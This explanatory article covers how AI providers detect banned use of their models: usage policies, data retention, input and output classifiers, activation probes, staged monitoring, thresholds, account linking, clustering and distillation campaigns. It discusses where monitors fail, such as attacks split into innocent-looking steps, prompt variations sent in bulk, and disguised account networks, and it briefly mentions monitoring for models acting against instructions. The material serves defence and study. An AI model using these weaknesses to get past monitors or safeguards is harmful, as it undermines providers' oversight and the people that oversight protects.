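# Detecting and responding to banned user activity on deployed AI systems

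## What counts as banned use and what a provider can see

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer written requests, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. The providers, the companies that run these models and give people access to them, each publish a usage policy listing what nobody may use the model for. Some people break these rules by having a model write phishing emails or attack code, asking it to help plan violence, or harvesting its answers to build a competitor. Finding these people and cutting off their access is now a distinct job at the large providers, more like a bank's fraud detection than the research that produced the models.

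OpenAI used to make developers register their applications. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company ended that rule on November 9, 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and switched to "a combination of automated and manual methods" of monitoring. Since then, providers have mostly granted access first and monitored use afterwards, though they have brought back some vetting for the riskiest kinds of work.

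### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026, eight days after the policy introduced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The two overlap heavily, with both covering weapons, computer intrusion, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children, harassment, and election interference. Both also go well beyond criminal law. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, and political campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans erotic chats and "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Banned use therefore ranges from a student cheating on an essay with ChatGPT to a gang committing extortion, and nobody expects the same response to both.

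For detection, the distinction that matters between banned uses is how hard they are to recognise. Neither company sorts them this way, but doing so gives roughly three groups.

Some uses are criminal no matter who is asking, such as forged identity papers, extortion, human trafficking and sexual material involving children. A provider can usually recognize these from the text of the conversation, because almost no honest purpose would produce it. Both companies commit to reporting the child sexual abuse material they find, OpenAI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic to "relevant authorities".

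Many requests are harmful or harmless depending on who is asking and why. A request to find the weak point in a web server reads the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a tester hired by the server's owner. Anthropic's rules on computer intrusion depend on whether the system's owner has given permission, which the conversation may not show. Its surveillance rules similarly allow monitoring a bank account for fraud if the account holder agreed to it, but prohibit tracking a person's movements without consent. Violence raises the same problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent.

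Influence operations are another awkward case because a single post can pass for ordinary marketing copy. The offence is publishing it under the names of two hundred invented people. Anthropic gathered its rules on influence operations into a single section this autumn, after seeing state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

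Providers partly address this by settling the question of intent outside the conversation. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which professionals can apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners and requires its approval for national-security, intelligence and police uses. Anthropic also tells users that an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The same caution applies to its investigators, because a long record of blocked requests may belong to a chemist doing legitimate work.

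Other breaches are commercial, where the content is harmless but the provider objects to what the customer does with it. The main one is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In October 2026, OpenAI tightened its wording to bar customers from using its models to write training data for a substitute model, or to grade, rank, filter or correct such data, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, since it covers only models meant as alternatives to its own. Anthropic bans unauthorised training on outputs more broadly. It also bans stolen payment methods, access from unsupported countries, and ban evasion, where a banned user returns by another route.

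Both companies also restrict resale. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. Unauthorised resale makes banned use harder to detect and respond to, because the reseller's account sits between the provider and the person typing.

### Routes to a model

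How much banned use a provider can notice depends on how users reach the model. Most people use a consumer app or website. Developers connect their own software through a programming interface (API) and identify themselves with a secret key, which works like a password. Many businesses build products on that interface, such as help-desk chatbots, and the people who use those products may not know which model is behind them. Large companies often buy access from a cloud company instead. Some model developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run.

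| Route | Whom the provider can identify | What text the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account holder, through contact details, network address and, for paying users, payment details | Whole conversations |
| Programming interface with a key | The developer or company that owns the key | Requests and answers, for as long as the contract allows |
| Business customer's product | The business, but seldom the person typing | The same, with many strangers' requests under one key |
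| Cloud reseller | Often only the cloud company knows the customer | On some services none, because the text stays with the cloud company |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | None |

A key identifies an account rather than a person, so anyone who steals one looks like the customer. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen over the preceding months involved enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. It added that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

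Identifying a user is even harder when the request comes through another company's product. Anthropic's policy binds the end users of its customers' products, who have no account with Anthropic and have probably never read the policy. The provider may see a plainly criminal request and know only that it came through a tutoring company, for example. Banning that company's API key would cut off everyone else who uses the product. Anthropic does let business customers register profiles of their own end customers, which would help narrow down a case.

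When customers use Claude through a cloud company, who handles their data depends on the service they choose. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles the data on Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft's Foundry and one of two Google Cloud services, while the cloud company handles it on Amazon Bedrock and the other Google service. Anthropic may therefore be able to see an Amazon customer's activity on Claude Platform on AWS but not on Bedrock.

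When people download a model's weights, the publisher has no accounts to ban or logs to read. It can forbid certain uses in a licence, but it can't see when someone breaches the terms. A company that hosts the model for others is itself a provider and can monitor its own customers. None of the methods described below work against someone who runs the model on private hardware.

### How long the text lasts

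A provider that sees a request as it arrives can review it later only if it keeps a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. The logs may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, the models that score text or behaviour for signs of banned use. Providers can keep records much longer after a flag, the signal that a conversation or account may involve such use. When its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

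Many banks, hospitals and law firms will not let a provider keep their data for even 30 days. Providers offer them contracts with zero data retention, under which prompts and responses are not stored once the model has answered. Automated systems still check each request, however, and some data is kept. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may also keep flagged text. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as suspected child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. Providers also keep account and billing records, which are separate from conversation content. But they can no longer compare today's request with last week's.

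That became a serious dispute in 2026. On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes the Claude Fable models, however customers accessed them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that a classifier can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together. These include espionage and extortion campaigns, and attempts to get a prompt through by sending hundreds of slight variations of it. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in circumstances such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

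Regulated customers objected, and on August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios contrasted the two companies' approaches in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity.

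Anthropic announced something close to this on September 1, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so they presumably went without the checks across requests that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The public beta arrived in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and that the cloud company runs the safeguards on Bedrock and the Google-managed service.

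These systems restore some of the lost memory, but they leave the customer to judge whether an alert is right. That works for a stolen key or a rogue employee, where the customer is a victim and wants to know, but it works poorly when the customer is the culprit. OpenAI can at least act on an alert's category and severity, though it cannot read the conversation to check the alert. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse the new systems catch compared with ordinary retention.

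### Scale and the measures of detection

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 29, 2026. No staff could read more than a small fraction of what that many people type, so software does the first sorting. Several measures help describe how well it works. Recall is the share of real violations that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. The base rate is the share of all conversations or accounts that involve banned use. Detection lag is the time between when banned use starts and when the provider discovers it.

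The base rate causes most of the trouble. Precision follows from the other three quantities:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion users is doing something seriously wrong, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Only the user count is real. The detector catches 108,000 of the 120,000 offenders, but it also flags about 12 million innocent people. Precision is just under 1%, so a reviewer would go through more than a hundred flagged accounts to find one offender. A detector whose accuracy sounds excellent can therefore be useless as grounds for banning anyone. To make even half of the flags correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless user in 11,000.

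If a provider keeps text for 30 days and discovers a campaign 90 days after it began, it will have already deleted the text from the first 60 days, except for whatever a classifier flagged at the time.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child safety reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. This count includes only what OpenAI found and reported, and nobody knows how much it missed, so recall can't be calculated from it. In the same six months, the company received 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergencies.

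### The order of work

Cases follow a fairly regular sequence. The provider first detects suspicious activity through its classifiers or outside sources; Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources among its leads. Investigators then read what they can access, work out what the user was doing, and look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group (account linking). If the suspicion holds up, the provider bans the user or takes a milder step, such as a warning or a limit on use. In a few cases it also makes a referral, which means reporting the user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI does this when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The provider then has to keep banned users from returning through new accounts, resellers or stolen credentials, hear appeals, and reverse mistaken bans. Engineers repair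 the classifiers and safeguards that let the activity through, and the provider may publish its findings in a threat report so that other companies can learn what to look for.

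## Flagging a single conversation

Most detection starts with one request and the model's answer to it. Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues consider current training methods too fragile to rely on (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Providers therefore run separate checks alongside the model that can stop an answer or flag the conversation for someone to look at later.

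### From the cheapest check to the dearest

OpenAI lists hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among the tools that scan ChatGPT. When a user uploads a picture, software can convert it into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and look for it in a database of hashes from known child abuse images. A match is strong evidence, because two unrelated pictures rarely share a hash. But hash-matching misses images that nobody has catalogued yet.

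A blocklist does a similar job for text. Software searches the request for particular strings, such as the address of a known phishing site. The search takes very little computation and works well for exact items but poorly for whole subjects. A list that includes the name of a nerve agent will match a poisoner's question, a history essay and a weapons inspector's report.

A text classifier is a language model, usually much smaller than the one it monitors, that scores how likely a passage is to break a given rule. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Each receives only half of the exchange, which is sometimes too little. For example, "Two teaspoons should be enough" is fine after a question about baking but alarming after one about poison.

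Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by building an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how hired testers attacked this design and one with separate input and output classifiers. They found 2 serious holes in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, although two holes is a small number to base a ratio on. It also cost 50% more to run.

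Probes are far cheaper because they reuse work that the main model has already done. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns these into a score with one line of arithmetic:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

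Scores for single tokens are noisy, so one high score could cause a harmless answer to be flagged. Anthropic's team therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that only sustained high scores count. Google's chosen probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. Averaging over the whole of a very long prompt would dilute the scores from a short harmful passage.

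The check that takes the most compute uses a full-sized reasoning model to compare the conversation with the written policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the researchers, at the AI developer Reflection AI, use a language model to label training data for a probe. The model works through a fixed chart of policy questions. When an answer is uncertain, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. It labels a passage harmful or safe only if every route leads to the same verdict. Each passage takes several model calls, which is practical for training data or a few doubtful cases but hardly for all live traffic.

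The checks that need the least compute run first because almost everything people type is harmless. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. This order also makes the first check easier to build. If it only sends exchanges on to a better check, a false alarm uses a little extra compute and the user never notices. Engineers can therefore make it more sensitive than a check that refuses people directly, and use a weaker classifier that needs less compute.

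### Blocking and flagging

When a score crosses the threshold, the provider can block the answer at once or let it through and flag it for later review. Blocking has to be fast, because chatbots send text to the user as they write it. An exchange classifier scores the answer in small batches, and a high score stops the rest, though the user may already have read the beginning. If the model is an agent that runs commands on a computer, a late block may be useless because the command has already run. As Alfano and colleagues point out, the system can hold back output until a text monitor has checked it, but frequent checks of this kind add delay and cost.

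Review after the fact has no such deadline, so an offline check can use a slower model and the whole conversation. Trained staff then assess what it flags. In September 2026 OpenAI described its approach as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and "offline detection and threat disruption".

Blocking works when the harm would come from the answer itself. For example, someone who asks for the recipe for a toxin and never receives it gains nothing from asking. Blocking does much less when a user describes a plan to hurt a neighbour, because the neighbour is in the same danger whether or not the chatbot replies. In that case, the system needs to flag the conversation for a person to read.

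A mistaken block denies the user one answer, while a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time and may expose a private conversation to a stranger. A provider can use the same score for both decisions but has no reason to use the same threshold.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its first design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An input classifier and an output classifier guarded the model, mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both were trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. With the classifiers, running the guarded model took 23.7% more computation, and the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real Claude conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

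The 2026 successor first scores every exchange with a linear probe. Exchanges above the probe's threshold go to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

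Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack method as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
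| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's 0.05% refusal rate is more fairly compared with the 0.073% its table gives for the updated version of the older design than with the 0.38% from 2025 that it uses. Two of the newer designs also refused less than the final one. The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it seems. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, but at the previous design's rate they would have found only one or two.

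However, the new design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 24% for the older one, so it can be used to check all traffic.

These figures don't include a recall for real traffic. The closest measurement comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to extract weapons information. Anthropic set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. But averaging it with a text classifier caught more attacks than averaging two text classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes.

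### Computer intrusion is harder

Far more people have an honest reason to ask how a computer break-in works than to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash about computer intrusion, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. They looked only at what users typed, not at the model's answers.

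| Test | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |

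The probe caught about 91% of short attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe did much worse when the malicious purpose emerged gradually. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks.

The best results came from using a probe and a language model together. In Google's system, the probe decides the clear cases, where its score is very high or very low, and passes the roughly 8% in between to Flash. This made fewer errors than either one alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, though the error margins overlap. Anthropic's system instead requires a second judgment before refusing, even when the probe score is very high. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

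Alfano and colleagues report better figures in November 2026 for a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score takes account of earlier messages. They trained it on labels for separate passages, whereas earlier work often labelled a whole turn or conversation. The score is meant to rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses. At thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, set up as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed text generation by 0.6% for 64 simultaneous users. When the team replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

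Two features of the test make these results look better than they should. A language model labelled the passages and left one unlabelled when it could not produce a definite answer, so the recall figure excludes the most ambiguous material. The replay also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, when a user could already have read most of the text. However, the team chose difficult harmless sessions for setting the threshold, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be below 5%.

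OpenAI has used staged checks for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast filter that checks only whether content concerns biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute on whatever the filter flags. The filter is simple, but it sends all biology content to the second stage, including students' homework. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to detect computer intrusion. OpenAI's latest general account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among its protections, and addresses misuse by users together with misbehaviour by the models themselves. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors models across most internal and external uses.

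That coverage is weak evidence of how well OpenAI catches users. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that OpenAI monitors all external sessions in which the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". But that monitoring looks for the model acting against its instructions, so it could miss a criminal whose instructions the model follows.

Outsiders can test a classifier properly only if they have access to it. OpenAI released open-source safety classifiers in 2025, which risked letting attackers study them too. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defences work may cause "some kind of short-term pain" but makes them stronger in the long term.

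### How two checks change the odds

Providers need more than one stage. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is a violation. The provider would have to find 1,000 violations among almost 100 million harmless conversations.

The first check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 950 of the violations and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless conversations. Precision is therefore below 1%, about the same as in the earlier example of 1.2 billion users.

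A second check rereads only those flagged conversations, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 855 of the 950 real violations and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false alarms, which raises precision to about 46%. Its false positive rate is ten times that of the first check, but it still helps because violations are about 1 in 100 of the conversations it rereads, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the first check. It also has to process only 0.1% of the traffic.

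The drawback is that missed violations add up across the two checks. The first check missed 50 violations and the second dropped another 95, so together they had a recall of 85.5%.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the second check can easily clear the remaining harmless conversations, since these already looked bad to the first check. Google's results suggest that this matters a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14% of harmless security questions. If the second check wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless conversations it received, about 14,000 false alarms would remain and precision would fall to about 6%. It therefore helps that Anthropic's probe and text classifier make different mistakes, because a second check that made the same mistakes as the first would add expense with little benefit.

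At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 refusals. If 1,000 of those exchanges were real violations, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. That share of mistakes may be acceptable for withholding one answer, but not for closing accounts.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent people. The table shows the effect of changing the first check's threshold while keeping the example's second check the same. The recalls and false positive rates are again invented, but the pattern is typical.

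| First check | Recall and false positive rate of the first check | Violations reaching reviewers | False alarms reaching reviewers | Violations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99% and 1% | 891 | 10,000 | 109 | 8% |
| Middle threshold | 95% and 0.1% | 855 | 1,000 | 145 | 46% |
| High threshold | 80% and 0.01% | 720 | 100 | 280 | 88% |

At ten minutes a case, reviewers would need about 137 hours at the high threshold, 309 at the middle one and 1,815 at the low one. Moving from the middle to the low threshold uncovers 36 more violations but requires about 9,000 more reviews, or 250 for each extra violation. That much work might be well worth doing to catch attempts to make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for catching students who cheat on essays. A provider therefore needs separate thresholds for separate harms. Precision alone is a poor guide to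 choosing them, because the high threshold has by far the best precision in the table but misses more than a quarter of the violations.

When Kramár and colleagues picked a threshold, they explicitly gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions much less weight, because they accepted that these would sometimes happen. The tenfold weighting is less lenient towards attackers than it sounds. In the example above, one percentage point of false alarms is a million conversations and one percentage point of missed attacks is ten, so the weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

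Providers can directly measure only the precision side of this trade-off, by reviewing the conversations the system flags. Recall also depends on how many violations the system misses, and nobody reviews the unflagged conversations. At the middle threshold, 145 of the nearly 100 million unflagged conversations are violations, or about 1 in 690,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Published recall figures therefore come from collections of known or staged attacks, and they may not hold for the misuse that people actually attempt.

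### What one exchange cannot show

A better classifier would correct some of these errors. Others would remain, because the exchange doesn't contain the information needed to judge it.

Professional need is the most common case, as with the attacker and the hired tester who both ask for a web server's weak point. Reflection AI's team met the same problem when it built its training data. The team treated writing a security patch as always harmless, stealing passwords as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose was malicious. It knew the purpose because it had written the scenarios, whereas a provider reading a live conversation has only what the user says about their purpose.

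A classifier can sometimes check fiction without judging the writer's intent. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist makes a poison, the classifier can ignore the story and score whether the chemistry would work outside it. Cunningham and colleagues judged answers this way in their tests, by how much usable detail the answers contained, whatever the reason given for the request. The approach fails for threats, because a short story about shooting a manager may contain the same details as a plan to shoot one and differ only in whether the writer means it.

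OpenAI notes that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. Over a week, a user might ask in separate conversations for a login page in a bank's colours, a polite email about expired passwords, and a script that saves what visitors type into a form. Web designers ask for all of these things, so a check that scores each conversation separately would correctly pass every one, even though together they give the user a phishing site.

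## Finding misuse spread across many conversations and accounts

If the phisher had made all three requests in one conversation, a monitor could have read them together, but it might still have flagged them too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking steps, typically seven. They took 582 harmful jobs and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset. Google's open model Gemma 4 played both the agent doing the work and the tools it used. In a harder version, the researchers inserted unrelated harmless requests between the steps.

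Most earlier tests measured only whether a monitor ever raised an alarm, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm counted as timely only if it came between those two points, because an alarm at message 1 would have been a guess and one at message 71 would have come after the data was sent.

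The researchers' preferred monitors, which score what the agent is doing rather than what the conversation is about, had an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one. But all the monitors could often identify a harmful conversation without locating the point where it became harmful, which is good enough for reviewing an account afterwards but not for stopping a theft. The test also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. If one live conversation in 10,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful one but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only about 0.1% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful.

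Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always improve detection. Pramod and colleagues cite Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better when given less to read. Pramod and colleagues also cite Hills and colleagues, who studied an agent that spread a covert task over several code submissions. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

### Summarising the summaries

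Anthropic faced a version of this problem in October 2024, when it released a Claude model that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the company's solution in February 2025.

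A language model first reduces each request and its answer, including any images, to a few hundred tokens describing what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can write one report on them all, usually about a single user. The report includes a harm level that determines whether a person reviews the case. It cites specific exchanges so the reviewer can check the model's conclusion against the original text.

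The model's instructions describe known harms and also tell it to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way, although the instructions didn't list them.

Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether a use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the second stage, saying only that the reports proved highly reliable in practice. At that stage the model infers a pattern, and a mistake could point reviewers at the wrong person. Reviewers read a random sample of each user's prompts as well as the cited ones, which helps if a report has cited only the worst. The system had also not been tested much by then, since apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it had found was some advertising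 spam on online marketplaces.

### Clustering conversations

A report on one user will miss misuse spread across a group whose members each do a little. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compares conversations across users. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions, and groups the embeddings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster. Analysts can browse from broad headings, such as writing assistance, to narrower ones without opening any chats.

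In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 100 million would have cost about $49,000.

In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated, since it doesn't generally ban people for a single violation of that kind. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

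Clio can also show where a classifier fails, because it samples conversations that nobody has flagged. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison gives a rough view of missed violations, which make recall hard to measure, but it assumes the model's ratings are correct.

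Clustering can't detect rare events, such as a single person planning something terrible, so Anthropic also needs the reports on individual users. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's output, because a cluster can include innocent people.

### Scoring an account

A simpler method is to keep a running score for each account, such as the share of its conversations that a classifier flags. Signals that are too weak to act on individually can together justify a review.

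Suppose that one account in 10,000 is malicious, and that each suspicious conversation is three times likelier to come from a malicious account than from an ordinary one. If the signals are independent, each one triples the odds:

odds after n suspicious conversations = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3ⁿ

One suspicious conversation raises the probability that an account is malicious from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is too low to justify any action. Eight such conversations in the same account multiply the odds by 6,561 and raise the probability to about 40%, which makes the account well worth a reviewer's time.

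If the same person spreads the eight conversations over four accounts, two in each, the odds for each account rise only ninefold, and the probability stays near 0.1%. If the provider can link the four accounts, it can count all eight signals together, which brings the probability back to about 40%.

In practice the signals are rarely independent. A professional security tester may have a suspicious conversation every working day, always for the same innocent reason, so the second adds little evidence to the first. If the first conversation triples the odds and each of the other seven multiplies them by only 1.5, the probability comes to about 0.5%. If the other seven add nothing, it stays at 0.03%. A system that triples the odds every time would give 40%, a large overestimate for people whose honest work resembles crime.

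The formula also leaves out every conversation that looked fine. Suppose that 3% of a malicious account's conversations look suspicious, compared with 1% of an ordinary account's. A hundred conversations that looked fine alongside the eight suspicious ones would then lower the 40% to about 8%. Counting only the suspicious conversations would penalise heavy users, who collect more false alarms because they have more conversations.

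Providers can spot some signs of misuse without reading conversations. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription. They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for traffic on the scale of a large company.

### Linking accounts and searching old logs

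Account linking relies on details that are inconvenient to change for every new account. Several accounts may share a payment card, a network address, or a combination of browser and device settings. They may also start and stop at the same time because one program is running them all.

Most of these links have innocent explanations, since families share cards and offices share networks. A wrong link can also make several innocent people look like one offender. If 1% of ordinary conversations look suspicious, then 800 conversations from students sharing one university address will include about eight that do. A system that treats the address as one person would add all eight to the same score.

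Determined operators disguise the obvious links between their accounts. In one campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Such a move is evidence that the two pools are linked, because unrelated customers would have no reason to take over the work.

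Investigators also learn patterns from confirmed cases, such as a peculiar sentence that appears in every prompt. They can search stored conversations for that sentence and find accounts that used it before anyone knew it was a sign of misuse. The search needs the original text because a summary will probably have dropped the sentence. An exact search misses reworded versions, which clustering by meaning can catch. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of the networks found with Clio would have evaded simple text matching.

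### Distillation as a test case

Illicit distillation is a difficult case because the individual requests may be ordinary. A company that wants to copy a model's skill at analysing data asks it to analyse data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

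In that post, published on February 23, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the accounts came from proxy services, which resell access to people Anthropic does not serve. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

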